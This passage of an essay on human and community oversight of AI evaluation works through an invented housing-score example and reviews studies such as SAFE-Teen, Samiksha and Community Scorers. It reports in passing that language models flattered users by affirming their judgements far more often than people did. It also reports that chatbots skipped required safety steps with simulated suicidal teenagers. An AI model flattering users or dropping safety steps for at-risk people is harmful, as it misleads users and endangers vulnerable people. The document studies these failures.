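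Clinicians catch 80% of the 60 clinical errors and 25% of the 40 demeaning replies, for a total of 58. People who have been homeless catch 40% of the clinical errors and 75% of the demeaning replies, for a total of 54. The two groups tend to catch different problems, but a city that looked only at the totals might treat them as nearly interchangeable and hire whichever was cheaper.

If either group's flag is enough to block a reply, a harmful reply gets through only when both groups miss it. Both miss 20% × 60% = 12% of the clinical errors and 75% × 25% = 18.75% of the demeaning replies. So together they catch about 53 of the 60 clinical errors and 32 or 33 of the 40 demeaning replies, or about 85 in all. If both groups must flag a reply, they catch only 80% × 40% of the clinical errors and 25% × 75% of the demeaning replies, or about 27 in all.

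These results assume that the groups' judgements are independent within each type of harm, so each group is as likely to catch a harmful reply that the other missed as one that the other caught. In practice, both groups would probably catch the most obvious cases. If their catches overlapped as much as possible, the "either" rule would catch only 78 harmful replies and the "both" rule would catch 34.

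Catching more harm also has a cost. Suppose each group wrongly flags 10% of the 900 harmless replies, again independently.

| Invented example | Harmful replies caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 58 | 90 |
| People with lived experience alone | 54 | 90 |
| Either group may flag | 85 | 171 |
| Both groups must flag | 27 | 9 |
| Two teams of clinicians, either may flag | 75 | 171 |
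| Each group flags only the harm it catches best | 78 | 88 |

The "either" rule catches 27 more harmful replies than using clinicians alone and raises 81 more false alarms, or three for each additional catch. The city could reduce the effect of these false alarms by sending a reply for a second look after any single flag and blocking it immediately only when both groups flag it.

The fifth row shows why it matters who the extra reviewers are. A second team of equally good clinicians would raise the total to only 75, because both teams are poor at noticing demeaning replies. Even 75 is optimistic, since people with the same training are likely to miss the same things.

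The result also depends on how flagged replies are reviewed. Suppose either group may flag a reply, but a clinician makes the final decision and dismisses anything she wouldn't have flagged herself. The total falls back to 58, the number the clinicians would have caught alone. If, to save time, she reviews only the replies that the other group has flagged, the total falls to 27. A city could use either arrangement and sincerely believe it had combined the two kinds of expertise. A clinician who listens to the reasons behind each flag would do better, but only if she is willing to uphold objections she wouldn't have raised.

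### Dividing the work by stage

Szymanski and colleagues propose dividing the work by stage. Professionals would write criteria before anyone sees an AI answer and, if the budget allows, return later to look for errors. Language models would draft routine checks, such as whether an answer covers everything the user asked. Lay users would comment on the answers during usability testing, which developers often do anyway. This would use professionals' expensive time sparingly and keep the AI's answers from influencing their criteria, but nobody has yet tested it in practice.

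It also brings lay users in rather late. That may be fine for the layout of a nutrition answer, but the former applicant's most useful knowledge is about the application form. By the time she saw a finished score, the city would have chosen the questions and decided what to predict. The peer specialists in New Jersey asked to be involved from the start for similar reasons. In the housing case, the psychiatrist and the former applicant should each write down what could go wrong before they see any scores or each other's lists.

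Even a sensible plan can be scaled back once work begins. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah et al., 2026) reports a 12-week ethnography, in which a researcher joined a team and observed its daily work. The team, three developers at an American university, was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching and wanted it to reflect the knowledge of the university's teaching consultants.

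The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but this would have threatened the lecturers' privacy and trust. Instead, they paid 18 experts to answer questions from a simulated lecturer. This produced over 130 conversations, too few to train the model, so the team generated about 1,000 artificial ones in a similar style. They didn't have time to evaluate these artificial conversations directly before training the model on them.

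To evaluate the chatbot, the developers drafted criteria and revised them with experts in three 90-minute workshops. A second language model would then judge the chatbot by these criteria. Some experts had trouble remembering whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. They noticed that the judge's scores differed from their own, but couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so they made mostly small edits.

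The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's replies. The experts had to read whole conversations, choose the relevant criteria and justify each score, which quickly proved too tedious. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would rate a reply. They also adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' ratings and their own.

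Each of these decisions was understandable, but together they meant that the experts no longer judged the chatbot and had only helped write the criteria others used to judge it. The developers may have learned enough to catch obvious mistakes, but they would have needed to regularly compare their ratings with new expert ratings to know whether they were still applying the criteria as the experts intended.

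They also considered dropping criteria on which most replies scored perfectly, because these didn't help them compare models. Dropping such criteria makes sense when choosing between two models but is dangerous for oversight. Even if a chatbot has never told anyone to stop their medication, overseers should still check for this after every update.

This was one team at one university, and its experts were professionals rather than people with lived experience. The experts trusted the university, and some said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. One was still uneasy about giving the system "all my tips and tricks". An organisation that asks former applicants to describe the worst months of their lives should expect at least as much unease. It should tell them how it will use their contributions and let them check the results.

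### Dividing the work by type of harm

The city could instead have clinicians look only for clinical errors and people with lived experience look only for demeaning replies. In the invented example, they would catch 48 + 30 = 78 harmful replies. If half of each group's false alarms concern each type of harm, they would raise about 88 false alarms. The "either" rule, which lets everyone flag everything, would catch about seven more harmful replies but raise 83 more false alarms, or more than eleven for each extra catch. For a busy office, dividing the work by type of harm may well be the better choice.

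Someone has to define the types in advance, which is difficult. Suppose the chatbot sends a man to a clinic that requires an identity card, which he lost when he was evicted. The medical advice is correct and the wording is polite, so neither group has been told to look for the problem. A former applicant might well notice it but may assume that access to clinics is the clinicians' responsibility.

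In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk of *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each of two overseers does less because the other is there. They recommend clearer roles and ways to hold each overseer accountable. They found the risk by working through a template rather than by watching two overseers fail, so its size is unknown.

The drop in vigilance wouldn't have to be enormous to cancel the benefit of a second group. Suppose that under the "either" rule, each group relaxes and catches only 60% of what it would have caught alone. The clinicians' rates fall to 48% and 15%, and the other group's fall to 24% and 45%. Together they catch about 58 harmful replies, no more than attentive clinicians would have caught alone.

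The city should therefore name one person to be accountable for each type of harm, and someone for problems that fit no category, while allowing everyone to report anything. If the city planted known errors of each type and scored the two groups separately, it could see whether either group had begun to rely on the other.

### Deciding together

Unlike separate reviewers, members of a joint panel can explain to each other what they saw. The psychiatrist can learn why a sentence about commitment is insulting, and the former applicant can learn why stopping a particular drug is dangerous. Discussion also makes it easier to discover that two people who seemed to disagree had noticed different problems.

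Panel discussion is too slow to use for every reply. In the invented example, the two groups disagree on about 221 of the 1,000 replies, harmful and harmless combined. At ten minutes each, the panel would need about 37 hours to discuss them. It could instead discuss a random sample of these replies, along with any that involve serious danger, and turn its conclusions into rules for the reviewers. It should also look at a few replies that nobody flagged, because the groups sometimes miss the same thing.

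On a panel, a former applicant may also find it hard to contradict a psychiatrist whose opinion could affect her friends' chances of a flat. Peng and colleagues kept service users and staff apart for a related reason, although both groups came from an organisation that prides itself on equality. Members should therefore write down their judgements before they meet, as in Crafa and Scantamburlo's moral exercises. If the psychiatrist speaks first and everyone else agrees, the written judgements will show whether they held that view beforehand.

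### Oversight as a set of relationships

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the interaction between a system and the person assigned to watch it, which is where the law tends to focus. The argument builds on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interactions with others. If so, a professional's ability to oversee an AI system also depends on who she can talk to. Banks includes professionals' relationships with each other, with the system's developers and with the people it affects.

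AI may weaken the relationships among professionals. A caseworker who sees a precise score may no longer ask a colleague about a puzzling case. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. Someone used to constant agreement may become less willing to listen when a second reviewer tells her she is wrong.

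Professionals and developers need each other because neither group understands the whole system. Professionals can help correct data, monitor models and explain where a tool conflicts with their values. Banks adds that developers should study how people work together at work, not just interview individual experts. A developer who spent a morning at the housing office might see an applicant hesitate over "has accommodation" and ask the caseworker what to tick. The developer would probably never learn about this by interviewing the psychiatrist.

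The theory helps to explain what happened to the university chatbot. The experts shared their knowledge with the developers in the workshops, but had no lasting way to correct the developers' misunderstandings of it. The theory also explains why the former applicant's knowledge has been of so little use to the city, since she has no regular contact with anyone who can change the system.

Banks goes too far in suggesting that professional expertise exists only in relation to its context. A psychiatrist who has just started at the housing office won't know which clinic has a six-month waiting list, but she will still recognise the signs of schizophrenia. Banks also doesn't test whether teams with better relationships catch more errors. A study could test this by planting the same errors in offices where reviewers meet every week and offices where they never meet, then comparing how many each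 group catches.

Close relationships could also make reviewers less independent. If the psychiatrist and the former applicant discuss every reply before judging it, they may come to notice and miss the same things. The solution is to have them judge separately and talk afterwards. Suppose these conversations teach the clinicians to catch 50% of the demeaning replies instead of 25%, while the two groups' judgements stay independent. Under the "either" rule, the total caught rises only from about 85 to 88, because the people with lived experience were already catching most of those replies. But the number the clinicians catch on their own rises from 58 to 68, which matters whenever the former applicant is ill or the city hasn't paid her to come in.

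## Affected people as evaluators of AI systems

Mental health is a useful field for considering affected people as evaluators, because a reply that reads well to a clinician can still put off the person who needs it. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 papers on the subject from five years of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics research. Half of the papers relied only on standard automatic measures, such as how closely a system's wording matches a reference answer. Just over half had no human evaluation, and 29% of those with human evaluation involved no mental health experts.

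The review gives no comparable figure for service users, but Arnaout and colleagues criticise the field for neglecting first-hand experience. They also want evaluators to ask some questions that users are best placed to answer, such as whether people find a tool acceptable and keep using it. Involving a psychiatrist at every stage of a study would not necessarily answer these questions.

### Teenagers and the SAFE-Teen test

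A professional evaluation can be thorough and still leave out the people it concerns. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and users aged 13 to 17, with a language model playing the users. Twelve American clinicians supplied the expertise. Five had worked with the researchers before. The researchers chose the other seven after interviews and a paid trial, from over 100 applications to an open advertisement.

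The clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with the teenager's opening message and a description of a safe reply, and a second clinician checked every scenario for realism. They also helped refine 22 safety criteria over 11 rounds. Ten of them rated 30 conversations so that the researchers could choose an AI judge, which then scored the rest. The chatbots' overall failure rate was 43.3%, or 24.9% with an added instruction stating that the user was a teenager. Even with that instruction, they failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases.

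Clinicians also judged how much the simulated teenagers sounded like real ones. Four of them compared two candidate models, and rated the one the researchers chose "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no adolescents validated the replies. No teenagers helped score the chatbots either, though the researchers cite earlier work in which teenagers named emotional dependence, harmful health advice and flattery as risks.

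Their absence matters most where safety conflicts with what a teenager wants. Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply. In 6% of the cases the researchers examined, this reasoning identified a risk but skipped or delayed a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had already refused it. One chatbot wrote in its reasoning that the user didn't want to tell anyone or call anywhere. The AI judge marked 68% of the replies in these cases as failures.

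A clinician would have good reason to agree, since a teenager in danger may refuse help they badly need. But if a chatbot brings up the helpline again right after a refusal, the teenager may end the conversation. Mock and colleagues point out that adolescents often fear that a professional will tell their parents. Although clinicians know what a chatbot ought to ask, teenagers are probably better judges of which ways of asking would make them close the app.

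There are obvious reasons not to show a 13-year-old conversations about suicide methods, but teenagers could have judged whether a simulated message about a quarrel with a friend sounded real. People of 19 or 20 could have reviewed some of the harder material.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) made more use of lived experience. It drew partly on material derived from that experience to build 200 simulated cases, most involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. But six clinicians rated the resulting transcripts, and their consensus became the standard for an AI judge. The judge matched that consensus on 94.2% of items, which is good evidence that it rates transcripts as clinicians do. However, agreement would be just as high if the judge overlooked the same faults that clinicians tend to overlook.

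Vowels and colleagues also compared the simulated patients' language with the language in 50 real conversations and found it similar. But all 50 conversations came from people who were not at risk, because the original studies had excluded anyone who was. So the comparison can't show whether the simulated suicidal patients talk like suicidal people. People who have been suicidal could help answer that question.

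### Samiksha, from topics to scores

Samiksha, a benchmark for health chatbots in India, gives people outside the professions much more of the work. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), presented at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, describes a pilot that ran from June to August 2025. Microsoft Research India, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project carried it out. Karya offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities, and the Collective Intelligence Project tries to involve the public in governing AI.

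To choose the topics, the researchers first interviewed representatives of five health organisations that work closely with Indian communities. Four of the organisations had already launched a chatbot. The representatives were unpaid and could spare only a few hours. The researchers had planned to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but soon switched to looser conversations. From their notes they drew eight broad topics, including maternal health, reproductive health and the care of older relatives, and added a category for everything else.

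Karya recruited 15 workers to write the questions, five for each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They were aged 19 to 36, 11 were women, and all used chatbots regularly. All but one had been to university, so they were not typical of the poor and rural communities that many such organisations serve. The workers wrote 810 questions at 10 rupees each, an average of 54 questions and 540 rupees per person. Coordinators discouraged questions that sounded like a textbook.

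These questions are the most convincing part of the project. One worker asked what to do when older women at home say a baby should breastfeed immediately after birth but doctors at the hospital prevent it. Another had heard from a friend that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Many health benchmarks use questions from medical exams, which rarely cover disagreements between doctors and family members.

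The method had its own biases. An example about snakebites led several workers to ask about rat bites, and the questions tended to be less urgent than those people ask in real life. The workers also adapted 260 questions from the logs of a working chatbot into each language. These were the benchmark's most direct evidence of what people actually ask, but many made little sense outside the original conversation, so the researchers left them out of the evaluation.

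The health organisations' criteria for a good answer were that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, reassure people without prescribing, and take account of people's families. They also disagreed with one another. One saw value in a slightly optimistic answer that directed someone to a clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

The pilot tested single answers rather than conversations, so the researchers reduced this advice to four criteria that non-experts could apply: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. This removed much of what was specific to the communities, since the criteria would suit almost any chatbot. A chatbot that sensibly began by asking the user a question might also well lose marks for completeness.

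Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated answers from three language models for 20 rupees a task. For each criterion they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and recorded a voice note explaining why. They also picked the answer they preferred from each pair they were shown. The researchers gave them no reference answers, partly because experts would have needed a long time to write them and partly because they might have brought back the institutional bias the project was trying to avoid.

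The workers found it hard to judge accuracy, even as a general impression, but were more confident about clarity and relevance. A person can tell that an answer about papaya leaves and dengue fever is easy to follow without knowing whether it is true. Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts need a separate set of criteria for accuracy and safety.

Two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the same answers, and their scores clustered near the top of the scale. The correlation between their scores and the workers' was about 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at about 0.40. The workers and both models ranked Llama 3.1 last, but the workers preferred Qwen3 overall while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M.

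Hamna and colleagues report that the workers penalised missing information, subtle errors and clumsy language that the AI judges tended to overlook, and conclude that the AI judges can't replace people in this setting. That seems right, but the low correlation doesn't prove that the workers were the better judges, because ratings also vary when people are unsure or use the scale differently. Doctors rating the same answers could have shown which of the workers' objections about accuracy were sound, but the pilot reports ratings only from the workers and the AI judges.

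GPT-4o was also the judge that closely matched clinicians in K-Bench. The two results are not directly comparable, because one measures how often marks on a detailed English checklist were identical, and the other measures how well overall impressions correlated in three Indian languages. Still, they suggest that automated judging works best once people have turned their judgement into a checklist, and much of what the health organisations wanted from a chatbot is hard to express that way.

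### What happened after the pilot

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six fields, with over 100,000 human ratings. The project also added a step in which experts and civil society partners reviewed a sample of the ratings. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that the community's assessments agreed with expert judgement, but gives no figures.

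Even high agreement between workers and experts would be hard to interpret. If the organisers judge ratings by whether they agree with the experts, a worker who notices something the experts missed appears to have made a mistake. But if the workers and experts always agreed, the main benefit of involving the workers would be the questions they wrote.

The same article describes a woman who writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but doesn't want him to go to jail. A chatbot answers in English by citing the law on domestic violence. A better answer, in her mixture of languages, would offer her a confidential helpline, or explain that a court can order her husband not to harm her without jailing him. The Collective Intelligence Project credits the helpline suggestion to the kind of experience a helpline counsellor in New Delhi has,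 and the explanation about court orders to legal organisations in South India. Much of the local knowledge that improved the answer was also professional knowledge.

Entrepreneur India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, a leading developer that makes the Claude models, was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests for fields such as agriculture and law. This suggests that the method is useful to developers, though it doesn't show that the workers' findings have led anyone to change a model.

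### Pictures of disability

Affected people have a special claim to judge how AI image generators depict them. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 people with disabilities, which found that these systems repeatedly produced the same reductive figures for different disabilities. A later study, *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025), gave 21 people with a range of disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs more freedom, letting them write and edit their own prompts in any words and on any topics they liked.

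This freedom produced findings that a researcher's list of prompts could easily have missed. The participants identified harms that earlier research had not discussed, in which disability combined with race and class. They also tried rewording their prompts, a common remedy for stereotyped images, but this mostly failed to improve how the images represented them. That result suggests the problem lies with the developers rather than with users' wording. Researchers can also use the participants' own vocabulary as categories for larger tests. But the participants had no say over the systems that produced the images.

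*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tries to turn such judgements into an automatic measure. It builds on *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, for which researchers spent three months with three disability organisations to define good representation. Two are in Kenya, one for people with visual impairments and one for people of short stature. The third represents little people in the United States.

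Each organisation assembled 400 real photographs showing how its community wanted to appear. The Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments wanted braille displays to look right, but it also wanted images of blind students in education and careers, because many people in Kenya assume that such students have few job prospects and that educating them is unimportant. One designated leader from each community then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, with a target of 300 images each. The researchers trained a model, which they call a Community Scorer, on each leader's ratings.

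On new images, the three scorers followed the leaders' rankings better than standard measures did, but their lead over the best ready-made alternative could be due to chance. The scorers reached a Kendall's tau of 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, and that alternative reached 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, 0.50 means that the scorer and the leader put 75% of image pairs in the same order, and 0.22 means 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

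The researchers also simulated a filter that blocks images with low scores. It let through 20% to 50% of the images the leaders considered bad and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. An ordinary AI judge let almost everything through.

Relying on one leader per community is a weak point. The researchers argue that each leader had authority to speak for the group, having first built a consensus with other members. But when the leader of the Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments rated some images a second time, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). A filter trained on these ratings would pass some of that inconsistency on to every user.

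These ratings mostly record how a community has agreed it wants to appear. An eye specialist has no better claim to decide that than its members do, so a panel of doctors would help little in checking the ratings. Comparing ratings with professionals' judgments makes more sense for Samiksha, where an answer about dengue fever can be factually wrong.

### Tests that anyone can write

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Weval, a free platform on which people write their own tests for language models. They describe a situation and the criteria for a good answer, and Weval runs the test on popular models and adds it to a shared library. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the example of an imaginary doctor in Mumbai who tells a chatbot that a well-nourished woman has joint pain, fatigue and hair loss. The chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections from poor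 sanitation, although an autoimmune disease is a more obvious possibility.

Evaluators on an open platform largely select themselves, which makes it easy to take part but favours people with time, confidence and a habit of writing things down. Nearly all the evaluators the Collective Intelligence Project describes are professionals, such as doctors, teachers and a psychiatrist. It argues that AI companies couldn't dismiss hundreds of such tests as easily as one. This is plausible, but its article supports the claim with imagined cases rather than an example of a company improving a model.

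The former applicant could use Weval to find out which chatbots recognise that someone sleeping on a friend's sofa needs housing. She couldn't use it to test the city's scoring system, which isn't a public language model. Her most valuable knowledge is about that system, but she can test it only if the city gives her access.

### Involving people before there is a system

Most of these evaluators judged systems that already existed. In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, a paper from the 2025 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), Gautam, Chandra and colleagues instead propose using lived experience throughout a system's development. Their Lived Experience Centered AI Framework (LEAF) treats lived experience as retrospective, emotional and dependent on context, so how people look back on events matters as well as what happened to them.

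LEAF has four main dimensions: a person's sense of self, their health, their social and cultural identity, and how they learn. Developers are supposed to consider these at every stage, from design to evaluation and use. A developer who considered users' sense of self, for instance, might realise that past trauma can affect how someone responds to a chatbot in ways that ordinary user testing doesn't predict. Gautam and colleagues also want AI systems to ask users about their goals, much as the Indian health organisations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details.

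The framework comes from a synthesis of existing research, so it offers reasons and suggestions but no evidence that following it leads to better systems. It is also very broad. In health care, a company could arguably follow much of it by interviewing nurses without meeting a patient, because its "users" include clinicians as well as patients, and it counts the experience practitioners gain from years of emotionally difficult work.

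*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) makes a different criticism, that LEAF brings people into a process whose purpose developers have usually already settled. AIM instead begins before anyone has proposed a system. Its seven conditions include practical access, participants' control over the research and its data, and a real option to refuse, including by deciding that AI is the wrong response.

The researchers tried this in the Netherlands in eight sessions with 13 women and non-binary people of colour and five municipal policy workers. They began by asking participants to describe health care experiences that had been important to them, without mentioning AI. In later sessions, participants drew up rules, decided whether and where AI should play a part, and talked with the policy workers about their experiences.

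The practical arrangements are worth copying. The participants met in a community centre in their own neighbourhood, with food and drink, and the same researcher led every session. The researchers also made sure their payments didn't reduce participants' state benefits, which Dutch residents can lose if they earn too much. Without a similar check, the city could offer the former applicant a fee smaller than the benefits she would lose by accepting it.

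Participants described the sessions as substantive and asked for them to continue. The paper presents the sessions as a worked example rather than a test of whether AIM is effective. The participants were judging health care and possible uses of AI in it, so they were closer to advisers on design than to evaluators of an existing system. It is not yet known whether their decisions would hold up in work with an actual developer.

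### Communities in the Loop in Austin

*Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes Communities in the Loop, through which residents of Austin, Texas, took their views directly to the city. An organisation called Measure ran it with the city and the Austin AI Alliance. About 409 residents attended five meetings in 2025 and 2026, where they discussed what oversight and accountability should mean, and Measure published briefs based on what they said.

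According to Styles and colleagues, these briefs directly informed the city's recommendations on AI policy. If so, the residents had more influence on government than the participants in any of the other schemes. But this is the organisers' account, and "informed" could mean that the city quoted a brief in an appendix or that it adopted a new rule. An example of a recommendation that the city would not have made without the briefs would be much stronger evidence.

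Styles and colleagues don't think consultation is enough. They argue that the people closest to a harm often recognise it first but are the last to be believed, and that even an accurate warning achieves little if it comes too late. They want community reports to have a defined route to someone who can pause or redirect a system. One of them, Jose Teran, proposes setting thresholds in advance, based on both unusual statistics and harms residents report.

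Such a threshold would be easy to write for the housing office. If three applicants reported within a month that the same question had misled them, the analyst would have to investigate, and the city would suspend the question if the fault proved common. This rule wouldn't depend on whether a manager found the applicants credible.

### Reviewing distressing material

The work can also harm the people who do it, especially when it involves *red teaming*, which means trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Someone who has escaped a violent partner may know which innocent-sounding questions such a partner would ask a chatbot to find her, but testing those questions could bring back memories of the abuse.

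Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues organised a workshop at CHI 2026 on how to expand red teaming while protecting the expertise and well-being of the people involved (*Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, 2026). They suggest building libraries of scenarios, giving red teamers roles to play, and checking automated tests against human expertise. With a scenario library, a survivor could describe a dangerous question once and software could test variations of it. These are topics for the workshop to develop, and there is little evidence yet about which protections work.

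Even ordinary evaluation can harm the people who do it. The 21 people who wrote prompts about their own disabilities and health conditions described harmful effects they experienced while creating the images. In Samiksha, the workers who wrote questions could skip any topic, which is a simple and sensible precaution.

The Community Scorers researchers went further and removed truly offensive images, such as those with deformed bodies, before the leaders saw them. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that nobody has validated the scorers for detecting extreme harm. The filter is therefore least dependable for some of the images that would hurt people most. Someone else has to screen for these images, such as trained staff using the community's written description of what is unacceptable.

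Samiksha paid by the task, which is reasonable for questions about diet but would penalise a reviewer who needed twenty minutes to recover from a conversation about suicide. If the city asks former applicants to review such conversations, it should pay them by the hour, let them stop without giving a reason, and not hold skipped items against them.

### Comparison with professionals and control over a system

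These schemes offer different kinds of evidence. The table leaves out LEAF because nobody has yet tried out the framework in this way.

| Scheme | Comparison with a professional panel | Strongest result | Participants' power over a running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | None in the pilot; a later check of a sample, without published figures | Realistic questions that exam-based tests lack | None |
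| Image prompts by 21 people | None reported | Previously undiscussed harms involving race and class | None |
| Community Scorers | None, and of doubtful use here | A filter that blocks many disliked images in a simulation | None so far |
| Weval | None reported | A working platform for writing tests | None |
| *AI From the Margins (AIM)* | None; policy workers joined the discussion | Participants decided whether AI should be involved at all | None; no system existed yet |
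| Communities in the Loop | None reported | Reported influence on city policy recommendations | None reported |

None of these projects shows how often affected people catch faults that professionals miss. Samiksha and the study with 21 participants come closest, since both produced specific material that earlier evaluations lacked, but a professional panel given the same freedom might have produced some of it too. Weval and AIM mainly show that affected people can feasibly take part in evaluation.

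The missing comparison could be inexpensive because Samiksha already has 810 questions, answers from three models, and the workers' ratings. Doctors who speak the same languages as the workers could rate a few hundred of those answers without seeing the workers' scores. A third group could then check any factual disagreements without knowing which group held which view. The results would show what each group tends to miss and whether it is worth paying for both.

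The last column matters more for oversight. The participants in these schemes could at most persuade somebody else to intervene, so their work was evaluation, however well the organisers treated them. Calling it oversight would mislead the public about who can stop the system and could make a token consultation look like a safeguard.

A newer project by Measure comes closer to giving affected people control. Thirteen community organisations are using a generative AI system to help plan their projects. When the system drafts something, such as a statement of the problem a project will address, the organisation's team checks it for stereotypes, cultural misreadings, invented facts and other faults, and the system then revises it. The team is in the loop, in Baum and Laux's terms, because no draft can move forward until the team has checked it. Styles and colleagues say the results are not yet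 complete.

This arrangement is easier to set up than the one the city needs. The organisations control drafts about their own work, so no official has to give up any authority, whereas the housing score belongs to the city and affects thousands of strangers. To make the former applicant an overseer, the city would have to give her a power she can use without anyone's permission, such as sending every application marked "has accommodation" to a caseworker until the analyst finds out how many of those people are sleeping on sofas.

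## Whether being affected gives a right to oversee

The city could give the former applicant some power over its scoring system because she knows things its staff don't, or because people whose homes depend on the scores have a right to a say in them, whatever they know. These are quite different reasons, but advocates of public involvement in AI often use them together. *The Right to AI* (2025), for example, combines four overlapping arguments, one of which is that democratic principles require input from the people a decision affects.

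### Knowledge and entitlement

Suppose the former applicant has since found a home and will never need the city's help again. The scores no longer affect her, but she still knows why people sleeping on sofas tick "has accommodation". That gives her a better claim to advise the city than a man who lost his home yesterday and has never seen the form. He has a better claim to a say, however, because his score may decide whether he sleeps outside this winter.

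Suppose the city has fixed the form and applicants have nothing left to teach it. The city still has to choose between housing the people most likely to end up in hospital or jail and housing those who have waited longest. No report from an applicant could show which choice is correct. If applicants have a right to a say, it covers this choice too.

In *participatory design*, the people who will use a technology help to design it. Its history also shows that an organisation can seek people's knowledge without recognising their right to take part. According to *Participatory AI* (2025), the Scandinavian movement that began it recognised workers' democratic right to shape their tools and promoted their expertise. Large American corporations took up the method in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products at lower cost. A company that wants only workers' knowledge can stop consulting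 them once it has learned enough. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) points out that the American version didn't need to benefit the workers who took part and was very unlikely to empower them.

*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* similarly separates the question of who should belong to a political community from how competent its members need to be. It also mentions proxies for those who can't take part themselves. On this view, an applicant too ill to attend a meeting keeps his claim but may need someone to speak for him.

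### The all-affected principle

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone affected by a collective decision should have a say in it. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the idea to Roman private law and gives it a narrower modern form, in which people's claim to a say depends on how a decision affects their essential interests. These are the interests that bear on developing their abilities and governing their own lives. The claim grows stronger as the effect does. Warren counts shelter, for example, as an essential interest, but not a seat at a new film.

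Applied to the housing office, the argument runs:

1. People have a right to a say in collective decisions that significantly affect their essential interests, in proportion to the effect.
2. The city's decision to allocate flats by score significantly affects applicants' interest in shelter.
3. So applicants have a right to a substantial say in how the city uses the scores.

None of these steps mentions knowledge. The second is hard to deny, so the argument depends mainly on the first.

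*Who Should Decide?* (2024) rejects any general principle of this kind. In an example it borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a rejected suitor may be heartbroken but gets no vote on whom someone else marries. Candidates for a university post don't get to vote on the appointment either. Decision-makers should often consider the interests of the people affected, but that concerns how they decide. Who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice and on what is feasible.

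Warren replies that giving the suitor a vote would let him impose an essential life choice on another person, which violates the equal worth that justifies democracy. People can also have a say without a vote, through public argument, legal standing or representation by an advocacy group. This reply works better for the suitor than for the job candidates, whose livelihoods may depend on the appointment.

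Like job candidates, two applicants for the same flat should have no vote when the caseworker chooses between them. But applicants can reasonably claim a say in the decision to rank everyone by forecasts of emergency room visits and jail bookings, because that rule sets the terms on which all of them compete.

*Who Should Decide?* also suggests a ground for inclusion that the all-affected principle misses. Its author, an Italian living in Britain in 2016, felt more wronged by having no vote in the Brexit referendum than by having none in that year's US presidential election, although the election arguably affected the author more. This is partly because Britain could easily have included its long-term EU residents, and partly because they had moved there on terms that Britain might now change without giving them a say. If the city switched from housing people in order of application to housing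 them by score, someone who had already waited two years would have a similar complaint, but a newcomer would not.

### Institutionalised distrust

Laux, whose work on human oversight draws on democratic theory, starts from the failings of the people in charge. Overseers may lack the competence for their task, or have incentives to do it badly. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn their citizens' trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, limited terms and independent courts. Laux calls for the same approach to oversight and proposes six principles:

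- Institutions justify their use of AI and their oversight of it, ideally with evidence that the oversight works.
- Auditors serve for limited periods, so that they don't come to depend on the firms they audit.
- Groups take some decisions that a single person might take corruptly or badly.
- No oversight body has unlimited powers.
- People can contest decisions and hold overseers to account.
- The public can see how oversight works and how well it performs.

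These principles can support a further argument about affected people:

1. Anyone with power over others may use it badly, through ignorance or self-interest.
2. Such power therefore deserves trust only if someone independent can check it.
3. The caseworker, the analyst and their manager all work for the city, which wants a short queue and a small budget.
4. So someone outside the city's chain of command should be able to check what they do.

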